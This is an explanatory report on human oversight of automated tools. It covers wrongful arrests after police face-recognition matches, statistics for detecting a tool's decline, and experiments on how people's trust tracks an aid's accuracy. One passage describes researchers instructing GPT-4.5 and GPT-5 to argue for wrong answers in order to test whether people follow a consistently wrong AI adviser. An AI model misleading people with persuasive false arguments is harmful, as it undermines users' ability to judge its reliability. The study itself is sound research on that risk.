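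Comparing the photographs can still clear someone, as it eventually did for Choudhury, so the ACLU goes too far in calling a detective's own comparison "worthless" as verification. After a face search, a clear difference between two faces is more informative than a likeness, because the software has already picked out faces that look alike.

In more than half of the 15 known American cases, a witness wrongly picked the software's candidate from a line-up, according to the ACLU. Witnesses may choose the lookalike less often than this overall, because when a witness rejects him, police are less likely to arrest him and the case is less likely to become known.

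### Officers had already received warnings

Police departments and software companies routinely warn officers that a face-search result is only a lead and needs other evidence to support it. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that such warnings have failed. In Louisiana, police had signed a contract with the software company Clearview AI that required further research to verify any identity. They still obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, a Georgia resident who had never been to Louisiana, based solely on the software's match.

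The ACLU reports that officers had received such a warning in most of the known cases. It cites *Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 *Washington Post* investigation of eight wrongful arrests. The reporters concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis, could have cleared most of the people arrested.

The officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that he had none, according to Killinger's lawyers, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. A general warning may have little effect once an officer sees a particular face that looks right.

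An explicit sign that a particular result is doubtful may not stop people from relying on it either. In a Jacksonville drug case from 2015, the software gave a low confidence score for Willie Allen Lynch. The ACLU alleges that an analyst still sent his photograph and criminal record to detectives and presented him as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

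It is harder to tell why the officers went ahead. Wessler lists undue trust in computers, poor training, pressure to close cases, racism and a lack of consequences among the possible causes, but says nobody knows which are responsible. A detective who wants to close a case might treat an anonymous tip just as uncritically. A researcher would need to compare how officers handle equally weak leads from people and from software before attributing these arrests to automation bias.

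### Why the counts differ, and what they leave out

In April 2024, Wessler knew of at least seven wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face searches. Two years later, Yu and Wessler counted Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, and by June 2026 the ACLU's total was 15. Some cases become public long after the arrest. Robert Williams's became public within five months, but Christopher Gatlin's, in St Louis, took more than three years and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five years. Police arrested both Gatlin and Kimberlee Williams in 2021, so more wrongful arrests had happened by April 2024 than Wessler knew of.

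Counts also depend on which cases qualify. The ACLU's June 2026 list of ten states includes neither Kentucky, where Osorio was suing, nor Texas, where another man had filed a similar lawsuit in 2024. Anyone keeping such a list must decide whether to include allegations that no court has resolved and disputed matches such as Lynch's.

American courts can expunge an arrest by deleting or sealing its record, which protects the person but makes the mistake harder to find. Dillon's arrest record is gone. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, investigated the Jacksonville sheriff's arrest of a 38-year-old father whom she calls Nick. A judge had ordered his case expunged too, but a police report survived.

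Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not show how well reviewers perform, because people outside the police usually don't hear about the wrong matches that analysts reject. Nobody knows how many face searches American police run, either. If 15 wrongful arrests came from 10,000 leads, the rate would be 0.15%, and if they came from a million, it would be 0.0015%. Reviewers might be catching half of all wrong matches or nearly all of them.

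The cases show that review can fail even when evidence against the match is plentiful and easy to obtain. But each involves an officer accepting one wrong result, with no record of how much that officer had relied on the software when it was more accurate, so they don't show whether reviewers miss a decline over time. Dillon's case comes closest to the question, because anyone who looked at the pictures could have seen that the software was working from poor images. Even so, an officer who overlooks a bad picture in one case might become more careful after learning that several earlier matches had been wrong.

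### Did Detroit's police learn to trust the software less?

Detroit is the best place to look for evidence that police can become more cautious after a wrong match. In July 2019, its police arrested Michael Oliver after a wrong face match and a line-up. That September, the department adopted a policy warning, partly in capital letters, that a match was only an investigative lead. Officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after another wrong match and line-up. In February 2023, the same thing happened to Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and was arrested for a carjacking.

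After Woodruff sued in August 2023, the police chief acknowledged that putting a face-search result straight into a line-up could taint it. In 2024 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed to stricter rules. The rules bar officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a witness's identification. Before any line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the face match links the suspect to the crime. Indiana state law restricts line-ups in a similar way.

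Detroit's police reportedly ran 91% fewer face searches after 2023. Officers could have lost confidence in the software after learning of its mistakes. But the new rules also made a match less useful, since officers could no longer turn it into a warrant merely by finding a witness who agreed. Even an officer who trusted the software as much as ever would have had less reason to run a search. The publicity and the first rule changes came so close together that we can't separate the two explanations using the number of searches alone.

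A better measure would be the share of candidates that analysts rejected before and after August 2023, for images of similar quality. If that share rose, the analysts had become stricter. If it stayed the same while searches fell, the rules or a reluctance to use the tool would more likely explain the drop. Even a rise would show only that people respond to lawsuits and a public admission of error. Detroit's police did not have to notice a quiet decline themselves, and nothing indicates that their software had become less accurate.

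The ACLU's 2026 list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that review has improved. The three known arrests happened over about three and a half years, or slightly less than one a year. Even if reviewers were no more careful than before, 91% fewer searches would reduce the expected rate to about one such arrest every thirteen years.

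## Could a reviewer tell that the tool had got worse?

Detroit's police changed their rules after lawsuits over wrong facial recognition matches, but a reviewer without that kind of outside evidence has only her own cases to go on. Her error counts will vary by chance even if the tool stays the same. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time will still make nine or more mistakes in about one of every 16 batches of 100 cases. Before blaming people for missing a decline, we should work out how soon someone with perfect memory who calculated perfectly could notice one.

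### How soon a perfect observer would know

Statisticians call this problem change detection. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed a rule called the CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed. Suppose an analyst learns the truth about every case and wants to know whether her software's error rate has risen from 5% to 15%. A wrong output is three times as likely after the decline as before it, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the total. A correct output is slightly less likely after the decline (85% against 95%), so it subtracts 0.11. The total never goes below zero, because otherwise a long run of correct outputs could push it so low that it would hide a later decline. When the total passes a threshold, the analyst concludes that the software has got worse.

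While the software is as good as before, the total tends to sink, so it stays near zero. After the decline it tends to rise. The average rise per case is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, explains. For outcomes that are simply right or wrong, it is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where p is the error rate before the change and q the error rate after it. D measures how much information each checked case carries about the decline.

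A low threshold catches a decline sooner but produces more false alarms. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average number of cases between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. If the analyst wants false alarms to be at least A cases apart on average, she can set the threshold at ln(A), and the delay is then roughly

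ln(A) / D

checked cases. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that no other rule does much better in the worst case when false alarms are very rare, a result whose history *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts.

If A is 1,000, the threshold is 6.9, and the analyst waits until the evidence favours a decline by 1,000 to 1. If errors rise from 5% to 15%, D is 0.070 and she needs about 98 checked cases, in which she will see about 15 errors instead of the expected 5. If errors rise only from 5% to 7%, D is 0.0038 and she needs about 1,800 cases, with about 130 errors instead of the expected 90.

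The formula is an approximation for very rare false alarms, and it is pessimistic here because a threshold of 6.9 produces false alarms much less often than once in 1,000 cases. If the analyst would accept one per 1,000, she could lower the threshold. By a finer approximation, she would then need about 40 checked cases to detect the rise to 15% and 260 to detect the rise to 7%. But a single alarm would be weak evidence of the rise to 7%, since the worse software would set one off about every 260 cases and the unchanged software every 1,000. The figures below all use the stricter standard of 1,000 to 1.

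Few analysts learn the truth about every case. If an analyst learns it for one case in ten, chosen at random, she has to wait ten times as long. At twenty searches a day, she would need about 980 cases, or ten weeks, to detect the large decline and about 18,000 cases, or about four years, to detect the small one. By then the software, the gallery or the cameras will probably have changed again. Unless somebody audits a random sample, the cases with known outcomes won't be random, because a department seldom learns that an analyst rejected a correct match, though it may eventually learn that it arrested the wrong man.

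Unlike any reviewer, the perfect observer also knows both error rates in advance and only has to decide which one applies. A reviewer has to guess what a decline would look like, and people's estimates tend to lag behind actual changes.

Detection is much faster when each observation carries more information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to a language model that starts to make things up partway through an answer. For each token (a word or part of one), the detector receives 33 measurements, which together carry about 3.5 units of information on the scale of D. That is fifty times as much as one checked case gives our analyst about the larger decline. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. A reviewer who only occasionally learns whether the tool was right or wrong gets far less information.

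### When nobody supplies the right answers

Many reviewers never learn which outputs were correct. What they do see is whether the tool agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for how often that happens. If there are two possible answers, the reviewer is right with probability a, the tool is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, they agree in a share

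ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of cases. They agree when both are right and also when both are wrong.

If a reviewer is right 75% of the time and the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, their rate of agreement falls from 72.5% to 67.5%. The drop in agreement is half the drop in accuracy, and it is hard to notice among the disagreements her own mistakes already cause. D is now 0.006, so she needs about 1,100 cases to detect the decline, compared with 98 when she had the right answers. A reviewer who is right only half the time learns nothing about the tool this way, because she agrees with it in 50% of cases however accurate it is.

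These figures assume that she forms her own opinion every time. Suppose she accepts 80% of outputs without looking and judges only the rest. Agreement across all her cases then falls from 94.5% to 93.5%, and she needs about 7,600 cases to detect the drop. Leaving the unexamined outputs out of the count lowers that to about 5,700. Either way, a reviewer who relies heavily on a tool gets little evidence that she should stop, and she may have had good reason to start relying on it, because it used to be accurate.

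She can detect the decline sooner by taking her own confidence into account. If she is sure of her answer and the tool contradicts it, the tool is probably wrong, but if she was guessing, a disagreement is only weak evidence of an error by the tool. Suppose she is sure in half her cases, where she is right 95% of the time, and unsure in the other half, where she is right 55% of the time, so her overall accuracy is still 75%. By counting disagreements separately for the two kinds of case, she could detect the same decline in about 360 cases instead of 1,100.

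This works only if the tool also gets worse on cases where she is sure. Poorer images would probably make it worse mainly where she is unsure, because sharp photographs remain easy for both her and the software, and the extra errors come from blurred ones that she can't judge. If the whole decline falls on the half of cases where she is unsure, she needs about 17,000 cases.

Shared errors are worse still, because they can make a failing tool look better. Start with a tool that is never wrong. The reviewer agrees with it whenever she is right. Each mistake that the tool then makes costs an agreement if she gets the case right, but adds one if she makes the same mistake. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and she would make the same mistake in a share s of those, the two agree in a share

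a + e(2s − 1)

of all cases. For the reviewer who is right 75% of the time:

| Share of the tool's mistakes that she would also make | Agreement when the tool is wrong in 5% of cases | Agreement when the tool is wrong in 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent errors) | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

In the middle row, the reviewer could not detect the decline however much she counted. In the bottom row, the tool makes three times as many mistakes, yet she agrees with it more often.

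Errors in face searches are likely to overlap in this way. Blur hides the same features from the software and the analyst, and a search of a larger gallery returns strangers who look more like the suspect to both. The overlap is probably far from complete, since people and software also make different mistakes. But an overlap of 50% is enough to remove the signal.

### Do people use agreement as a guide?

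People can learn something about an adviser without being told who was right. Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 volunteers to judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots. Volunteers answered, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and could then change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Only half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

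Volunteers without the tone still moved further towards the opinions of the more accurate advisers. They also reported trusting those advisers more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment found no reliable difference between volunteers with and without the tone, though with 23 people in each group it could easily have missed a moderate one. The volunteers had an easier task than a reviewer facing quiet degradation. They heard each adviser 100 times, could compare good and bad ones side by side, and never had to notice that one had changed. The advisers' errors were also independent of the volunteers' errors. When Pescetelli and Yeung made the errors overlap in later experiments, people without feedback misjudged the advisers as the agreement formula predicts.

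Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, varied how often a model agreed with people while keeping its accuracy constant. They asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their partners again. The workers made 20 predictions of a kind that most people feel sure about, each time seeing a model's prediction before giving a final answer. Three sets of model predictions were all 70% accurate but agreed with the workers' own first answers in about 45%, 67% or 90% of cases. Everyone then received the same advice on ten harder cases.

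On the harder cases, workers whose model had agreed with them the most followed it more than workers whose model had agreed with them the least. The difference was between a third and a half of a standard deviation, depending on the measure. They also followed it more when it was wrong. A correct answer could earn them a bonus, so they had good reason to do their best. They were using agreement to judge accuracy, although in this situation it carried no information about accuracy.

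In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 other workers, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. Workers given the higher figure relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them earlier no longer had a detectable effect on their reliance. If the same happens at work, giving reviewers an accuracy figure keeps them from trusting a model just because its answers match their prejudices. But it may also lead them to ignore disagreements that show the figure is out of date.

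A third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on cases they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed with it. Lu and Yin worry that people who doubt their own judgment may therefore not be alarmed enough by a glaring mistake. The experiment's result is less certain than the others because the researchers had to exclude about a quarter of the participants to make the groups comparable.

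### Five conversations with an adviser that is always wrong

The starkest comparison of people with and without feedback comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In its four experiments, people first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions each had two possible answers and were hard enough that people got only about half of them right. People then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

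In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In each participant's first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their minds.

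In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers, and the three advisers persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of their groups.

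Both experiments ended with a question on which the student had been unsure, so there was little to lose by following the adviser. The third experiment removed that excuse. It ended with a question that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and every adviser now argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, which the first two experiments had not done. About half the students had conversations, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming the adviser's answer. The table gives the share who gave up their correct answer:

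| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser with the good record. Without feedback, they followed advice 48% of the time from the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% of the time from the one that had always been right, a difference that could be due to chance. One-line hints produced the same pattern, which suggests that people can learn from an adviser's record without a conversation, although the conversations were much more persuasive overall.

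In the fourth experiment, everyone received feedback, and the adviser was either the newer model GPT-5 or another participant. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even in the first conversation, before it had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and that people lose it when they learn of errors. On that account, a person who never learns of any errors would have no reason to lose trust.

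The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had been confidently right about two and confidently wrong about the other two. Every adviser therefore agreed with the student exactly twice, whatever its accuracy (a was 50% in the agreement formula). Without feedback, even a perfect observer could not have judged an adviser's accuracy from agreement alone. The students' confidence didn't help either, because they were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. Reviewers who are usually right when they feel sure would have more information, so these experiments are an unusually severe test.

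But the students did have the adviser's arguments, which helped them somewhat. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, the always-right adviser persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. Students with the always-wrong adviser rejected many of its false claims, yet in the fifth conversation they followed it as readily as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

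The students' ratings of the advisers did not match how they used the advice. Without feedback, students in the second experiment rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. With feedback, students in the first experiment rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still followed its advice on the last question.

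Feedback also had a drawback in the third experiment, where it made students more willing to follow an adviser's first wrong answer after a perfect record. Of the students who received feedback, 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who did not. We would expect this from calibrated trust, since four good answers are a reason to believe the fifth. Feedback therefore protects people much better from a tool that has been failing for some time than from a tool's first failures.

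These results are limited evidence about quiet degradation. The adviser's accuracy differed between groups but did not fall over time, so nobody had months of good experience with it to unlearn. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, and the researchers paid nobody for correct answers. The adviser also used arguments to try to mislead participants, whereas a face search returns a wrong face without an argument. The hints were more like face search results, and people followed them far less often.

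### Feedback while reliability changes

Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, changed the reliability of an automated tool while people used it to identify targets. The changes varied in size and duration. One group of ten people received feedback on the tool's performance, and another group of ten received feedback on their own performance. The first group adjusted their estimates of the tool's reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and lasted long. The two groups did not differ in their trust ratings or their performance on the task.

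That result seems at odds with the finding that feedback changed what Jones and colleagues' students did. With ten people in a group, a real effect on performance could easily have gone undetected. People may also need a larger shock than most declines provide. The always-wrong adviser failed four times out of four, whereas a tool that falls from 95% to 85% is still usually right. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines the same problem along with people's confidence in their own ability, which matters because someone who distrusts both the tool and herself may keep following the tool.

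*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* re-analyses a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues to examine how large a decline must be before people report it. Sixty people each watched for unannounced failures in decision aids that started at 75% or 90% reliability and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points. They were more likely to report a failure when the loss was larger and when they had watched for longer, up to 100 trials.

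A perfect observer who knew every right answer would need about 160 cases to detect a fall from 90% to 80% at odds of 1,000 to 1, and about 280 for a fall from 75% to 65%. A hundred trials therefore left real room for doubt, and a participant who reported nothing wasn't necessarily careless. The calculation also implies that a decline of a given size should be easier to notice in the better aid, because ten extra errors per hundred double its error rate. Consistent with this, participants' reports of failure rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%. But later in the task, the better aid had to lose more accuracy than the worse one before half of the participants reported a failure.

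## Do people lower their trust when a tool's accuracy falls?

People usually lower their trust in a tool that gets worse, but they do so late and often keep using the tool much as before. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers reduced a tool's accuracy partway through without telling participants.

Early studies mostly looked at distinct faults. Lee and Moray found in 1992 that people's trust in an automated system fell when it developed a fault, then recovered shortly afterwards. In 2017, Yu and colleagues varied the error rate instead. Participants first saw 30 trials in which the automation was always right, then blocks of 30 in which it was right 90%, 80% or 70% of the time, in random order. Trust declined steadily during the 70% block but not during the other two. A block of 30 contains about three errors at 90% and nine at 70%, so people apparently tolerated a few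 errors. But some participants went straight from perfect automation to the 70% block, and they may have been reacting to the size of the drop in accuracy.

### Advice that got worse and then recovered

Peters and Scharlau had participants sort 216 images with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. The researchers then lowered its accuracy to 75%, 60% and 45%, for 24 images each, before restoring it to 90% for the last 72. Participants had sorted the images without advice in an earlier session, so the researchers knew how well each person did alone.

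Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. The second rating, just after the 75% stretch, hardly differed from the first. By the third, after the 60% and 45% stretches, trust had fallen and distrust had risen. Neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved again.

The paper's abstract reports that trust rose after the tool's accuracy fell, but its results, discussion and conclusion all describe a fall in trust, so the abstract is probably wrong. However, the signs in the published regression table, read literally, also imply a rise, so the direction is less certain than the text suggests. The change was small either way, well under one point on the seven-point scale.

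The first fall was hard to notice. Without advice, the average participant had a d′ of 0.95, which corresponds to about 68% correct answers. If such a person's errors were independent of the AI's, the formula for agreement gives these figures:

| Accuracy of the advice | Agreement with the participant's own judgement | Extra disagreements in 24 images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | – |
| 75% | 59% | 1.3 |
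| 60% | 54% | 2.6 |
| 45% | 48% | 3.9 |

The fall to 75% produced about one more disagreement than usual, which nobody could have told apart from chance. The three bad stretches together produced about eight more than usual, which an attentive person might have noticed.

Participants' accuracy fell and recovered along with the advice. Their d′ was 2.0 before the decline, about 1.35 during it and 2.0 afterwards. The dip doesn't show whether they relied on the advice less while it was bad, because people who kept following it at the old rate would also have made more mistakes. Once the advice recovered, they were evidently using it again, because their d′ was far higher than participants managed alone. They also reported using it as much as at the start.

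By then the advice was right 90% of the time again, so using it was sensible, but participants' trust had not recovered. It isn't clear whether they noticed the improvement or had never changed their habits, because someone who kept following the advice at the same rate throughout would also have regained the old level of accuracy.

### Telling people to stay sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would help. Before the session with advice, they told one group that the AI was very good at the task but could make some errors, and that participants should use its answers. They gave the other group the same information but added that some errors can be very obvious to humans and that intuition is a useful guide to the rest. They told this group to remain cautious and decide for itself when to rely on the AI.

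| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Followed correct advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was correct | +1.5 | +1.4 |

The changes in d′ compare each person with their own unaided performance. Wrong advice harmed the sceptical group slightly less than the neutral group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Correct advice also helped the sceptical group less, and that difference was more reliable. Overall, the sceptical group gained slightly less from the AI. The experiment had four versions, testing two kinds of image both in a laboratory and online, and the sceptical instruction helped in only one version.

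A general warning tells people that some answers will be wrong, but not which ones or when errors will become more common. A person who heeds it can end up rejecting more advice overall, including correct answers. When the advice got worse, distrust rose more in the neutral group than in the warned group, which hints that the warning weakened people's reaction to the decline. People who have already heard that a tool makes mistakes may be less surprised by a run of them.

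The instruction was mild, and participants read it only once, before seeing more than 200 images. Peters and Scharlau mention two other experiments. In one, by Bo and colleagues, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. In the other, by Metzger and colleagues, a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers. A constant reminder may work better than an initial one, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

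### When the tool gets better instead

If people's trust falls over an hour in which a tool gets steadily worse, they may have noticed the decline or become tired of the tool. To separate these explanations, researchers need a second group whose tool improves.

Researchers at Dalhousie University ran this comparison with 98 people. In each of 300 trials, participants first saw an automated recommendation, "blue" or "orange", and then a grid of coloured squares for 1.2 seconds. They had to say which colour covered more of the grid, although the split was only 51 to 49. For 45 people, the automation's accuracy started at 100% and fell by ten percentage points every 50 trials until it reached 50%. For the other 53, it rose from 50% to 100%. All of them knew that accuracy might vary between the imaginary places they were surveying, but not when or in which direction. They never learned whether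 an answer was correct. Every ten trials they rated their trust from 0 to 100.

In the group with the worsening aid, trust rose slightly at first, held up for a while and then fell. Trust also fell steadily in the other group, whose aid went from useless to perfect, so the first group's decline may not have been a delayed response to falling reliability.

A likely explanation for both declines is that people who began with advice that was right half the time decided the aid was unreliable and did not revise their opinion. Weariness with the task or the aid would be a simpler explanation, but a second experiment makes it less likely. Another 49 people used an aid that started at 70% accuracy, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, so 300 trials do not lower trust by themselves. The comparison is imperfect because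 the researchers recruited the 70% group separately. This group also trusted its aid less in the first block than the original group had trusted the 50% aid, which suggests that people's early ratings had little to do with accuracy.

Trust tracked reliability only loosely in these results. It fell some time after reliability did, and rose with reliability only from a reasonable starting point. The two original groups each spent 50 trials with a perfect aid, and trust rose slightly in the group that had those trials first but not in the group that had them last. A trust rating therefore reflects a tool's history as well as its current accuracy, so researchers can't use either the rating or the accuracy to infer the other.

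The participants also had very little evidence of how accurate the aid was. If a person is right 60% of the time, an aid that improves from 50% to 100% accuracy goes from agreeing with them 50% of the time to only 60%. And because the recommendation appeared before the squares, many people may never have formed their own opinion to compare it with. Consistent with this, trust followed reliability more closely in people who felt more confident in their own ability. These people had better evidence about the aid if their confidence was justified, but the researchers did not measure whether it was.

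### How an estimate follows a falling tool

People do better when they learn the correct answer after every case. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) and a companion paper, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues asked students to identify ships on a map with an automated aid. Each student classified a ship using a set of rules, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. The student then saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the aid would get the next ship right.

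The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it was right for 90% of the first 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% of the next 40, depending on the group, and 90% of the last 80. In another, its accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. On average, the students' estimates moved in the right direction, but they lagged behind its actual reliability and did not fully catch up. The latest outcome also had a large effect, with students lowering their estimates just after an error and raising them just after a success.

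Members of the team later compared several mathematical descriptions of how 240 of these students arrived at their estimates. The delta rule, a standard model of learning, did well. It assumes that people correct their estimate by a fixed fraction of their latest surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. If a student with α = 0.1 thinks the aid is right 90% of the time, her estimate rises to 91% after a correct answer and falls to 81% after a wrong one.

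Now suppose that the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. Each outcome removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining gap between her estimate and the truth, so after n outcomes her estimate averages

0.70 + 0.20 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten outcomes it is still about 77%, and after twenty about 72%. A higher learning rate would shorten the lag but make her estimate jump about more while the aid stays the same:

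| Learning rate α | Average estimate ten outcomes after a fall from 90% to 70% | Typical fluctuation while accuracy stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 77% | ±7 points |
| 0.3 | 71% | ±13 points |

No single learning rate suits both a stable tool and a changing one. The model that best described the students' estimates in seven of the eight groups therefore uses two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. In this model, a person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a large difference suggests that something has changed.

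For example, suppose the slow rate is 0.02, the fast rate is 0.3 and the threshold is 30 points, with both estimates starting at 90%. One error lowers the slow estimate to 88% and the fast one to 63%. The difference is 25 points, so the person still says 88%. A second consecutive error lowers the estimates to 86% and 44%. The difference now exceeds the threshold, and her answer drops to 44%. If the aid gets the next case right, the difference falls below the threshold and her answer returns to the slow estimate, which is now 87%.

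A person who learns this way reacts strongly to a cluster of errors and weakly to the same number of errors spread out. Peters and Scharlau cite a 2024 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which consecutive errors reduced trust more than scattered ones did. Learning this way makes quiet degradation hard to notice. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and its errors are independent, the chance that two given consecutive outputs are both wrong rises only from 1% to 4%. Most of the time the person would use the slow estimate, which lags far behind the aid's actual accuracy.

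One advantage of the rule is that even a reviewer with a long history of good results would react to a decline. Someone who gave all past cases equal weight would hardly react. After 1,000 cases at 90% accuracy and another 100 at 70%, she would still estimate the aid's accuracy at 88%. A model with equal weighting described very few of the students well. But they saw at most 160 cases, and people who have used a tool for years may become set in their opinion of it.

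The averages also hide large differences between students. Of the students clearly best described by one model, only 26% to 61% fit one of the two delta rules, depending on the group. Others seemed to keep their estimate until the evidence against it became strong, and then changed it abruptly. Between 7% and 47% were best described by a model with no learning, and these students were especially common in the group whose aid fell only from 90% to 70% accuracy. Some of them may have learned a little, since the comparison favours simpler models when a person's estimates move only slightly. Still, many students in that group showed no clear change in their estimates, even though the aid's errors had tripled and they had seen every correct answer.

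The students had one task, received feedback after each ship and had to think about the aid's reliability every time. Few reviewers work in such good conditions. However, the slider for the students' estimates returned to 50% before each answer, which may have slowed them down by pulling all their answers towards the middle.

According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and take each error too seriously. A decline in the tool's accuracy can then make their estimates more accurate, even if the estimates don't change. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines calibration and sensitivity separately, and varies how long people have used an aid and how noticeable its errors are.

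### Do errors weigh more than successes?

Researchers often say that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain. Part of this asymmetry follows from how estimates are updated. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, an error lowers an accuracy estimate of 90% by nine percentage points, while a success raises it by one. When the estimate is right, successes are nine times as common as errors, so the changes balance and the estimate stays near 90% on average. A strong response to a single error is therefore not evidence of bias.

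Trust is asymmetric if it recovers more slowly than it fell after equal changes in accuracy. The delta rule predicts equal speeds. Peters and Scharlau's participants fit this asymmetry better than the delta rule, because their trust was still low after 72 images with good advice. So do the Dalhousie participants who never came to trust an aid that had started badly. But participants in neither experiment learned the right answers during the main task, so an improvement was as hard for them to see as a decline.

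Slow recovery of trust can also be reasonable. A tool that has failed once without warning could do so again, because whatever caused the failure may return. An analyst who learns that her software performed badly for a month has reason to check it more closely than before, even after its accuracy is back to normal. For oversight, the more dangerous errors happen earlier, while people still trust a tool that has begun to fail.

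### Watching for a decline on purpose

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* re-analyses an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which 60 participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They knew that the aid might get worse, and reporting this was part of their job. After at least 60 practice trials to learn how reliable the aid was, they checked its answers for 100 more and pressed a button labelled "Failure" if they thought its accuracy had fallen for good. Each person did this twelve times, with different declines or none.

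The published curves give the chance that a typical participant had pressed the button by the end:

| Loss of accuracy | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

These are good results for such small declines, and they show that people can notice quiet degradation when they are looking for it and can check the tool's answers themselves. But noticing takes time. After 40 trials, the aid had to lose about ten points before half the participants would have reported a failure. After 20 trials, the figure estimated from the curves was 16 to 18 points, more than any loss in the experiment.

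Participants who used the weaker aid reported small losses more often, but nearly a third of them also reported a failure when nothing had changed (first row). Their extra reports came from a greater readiness to report failures rather than a better ability to recognise a decline. With the better aid, reports rose from 9% to 94% as the loss grew, so participants distinguished a ten-point decline from no decline more sharply. A department that measured its reviewers only by how many declines they reported would favour those who raise more false alarms.

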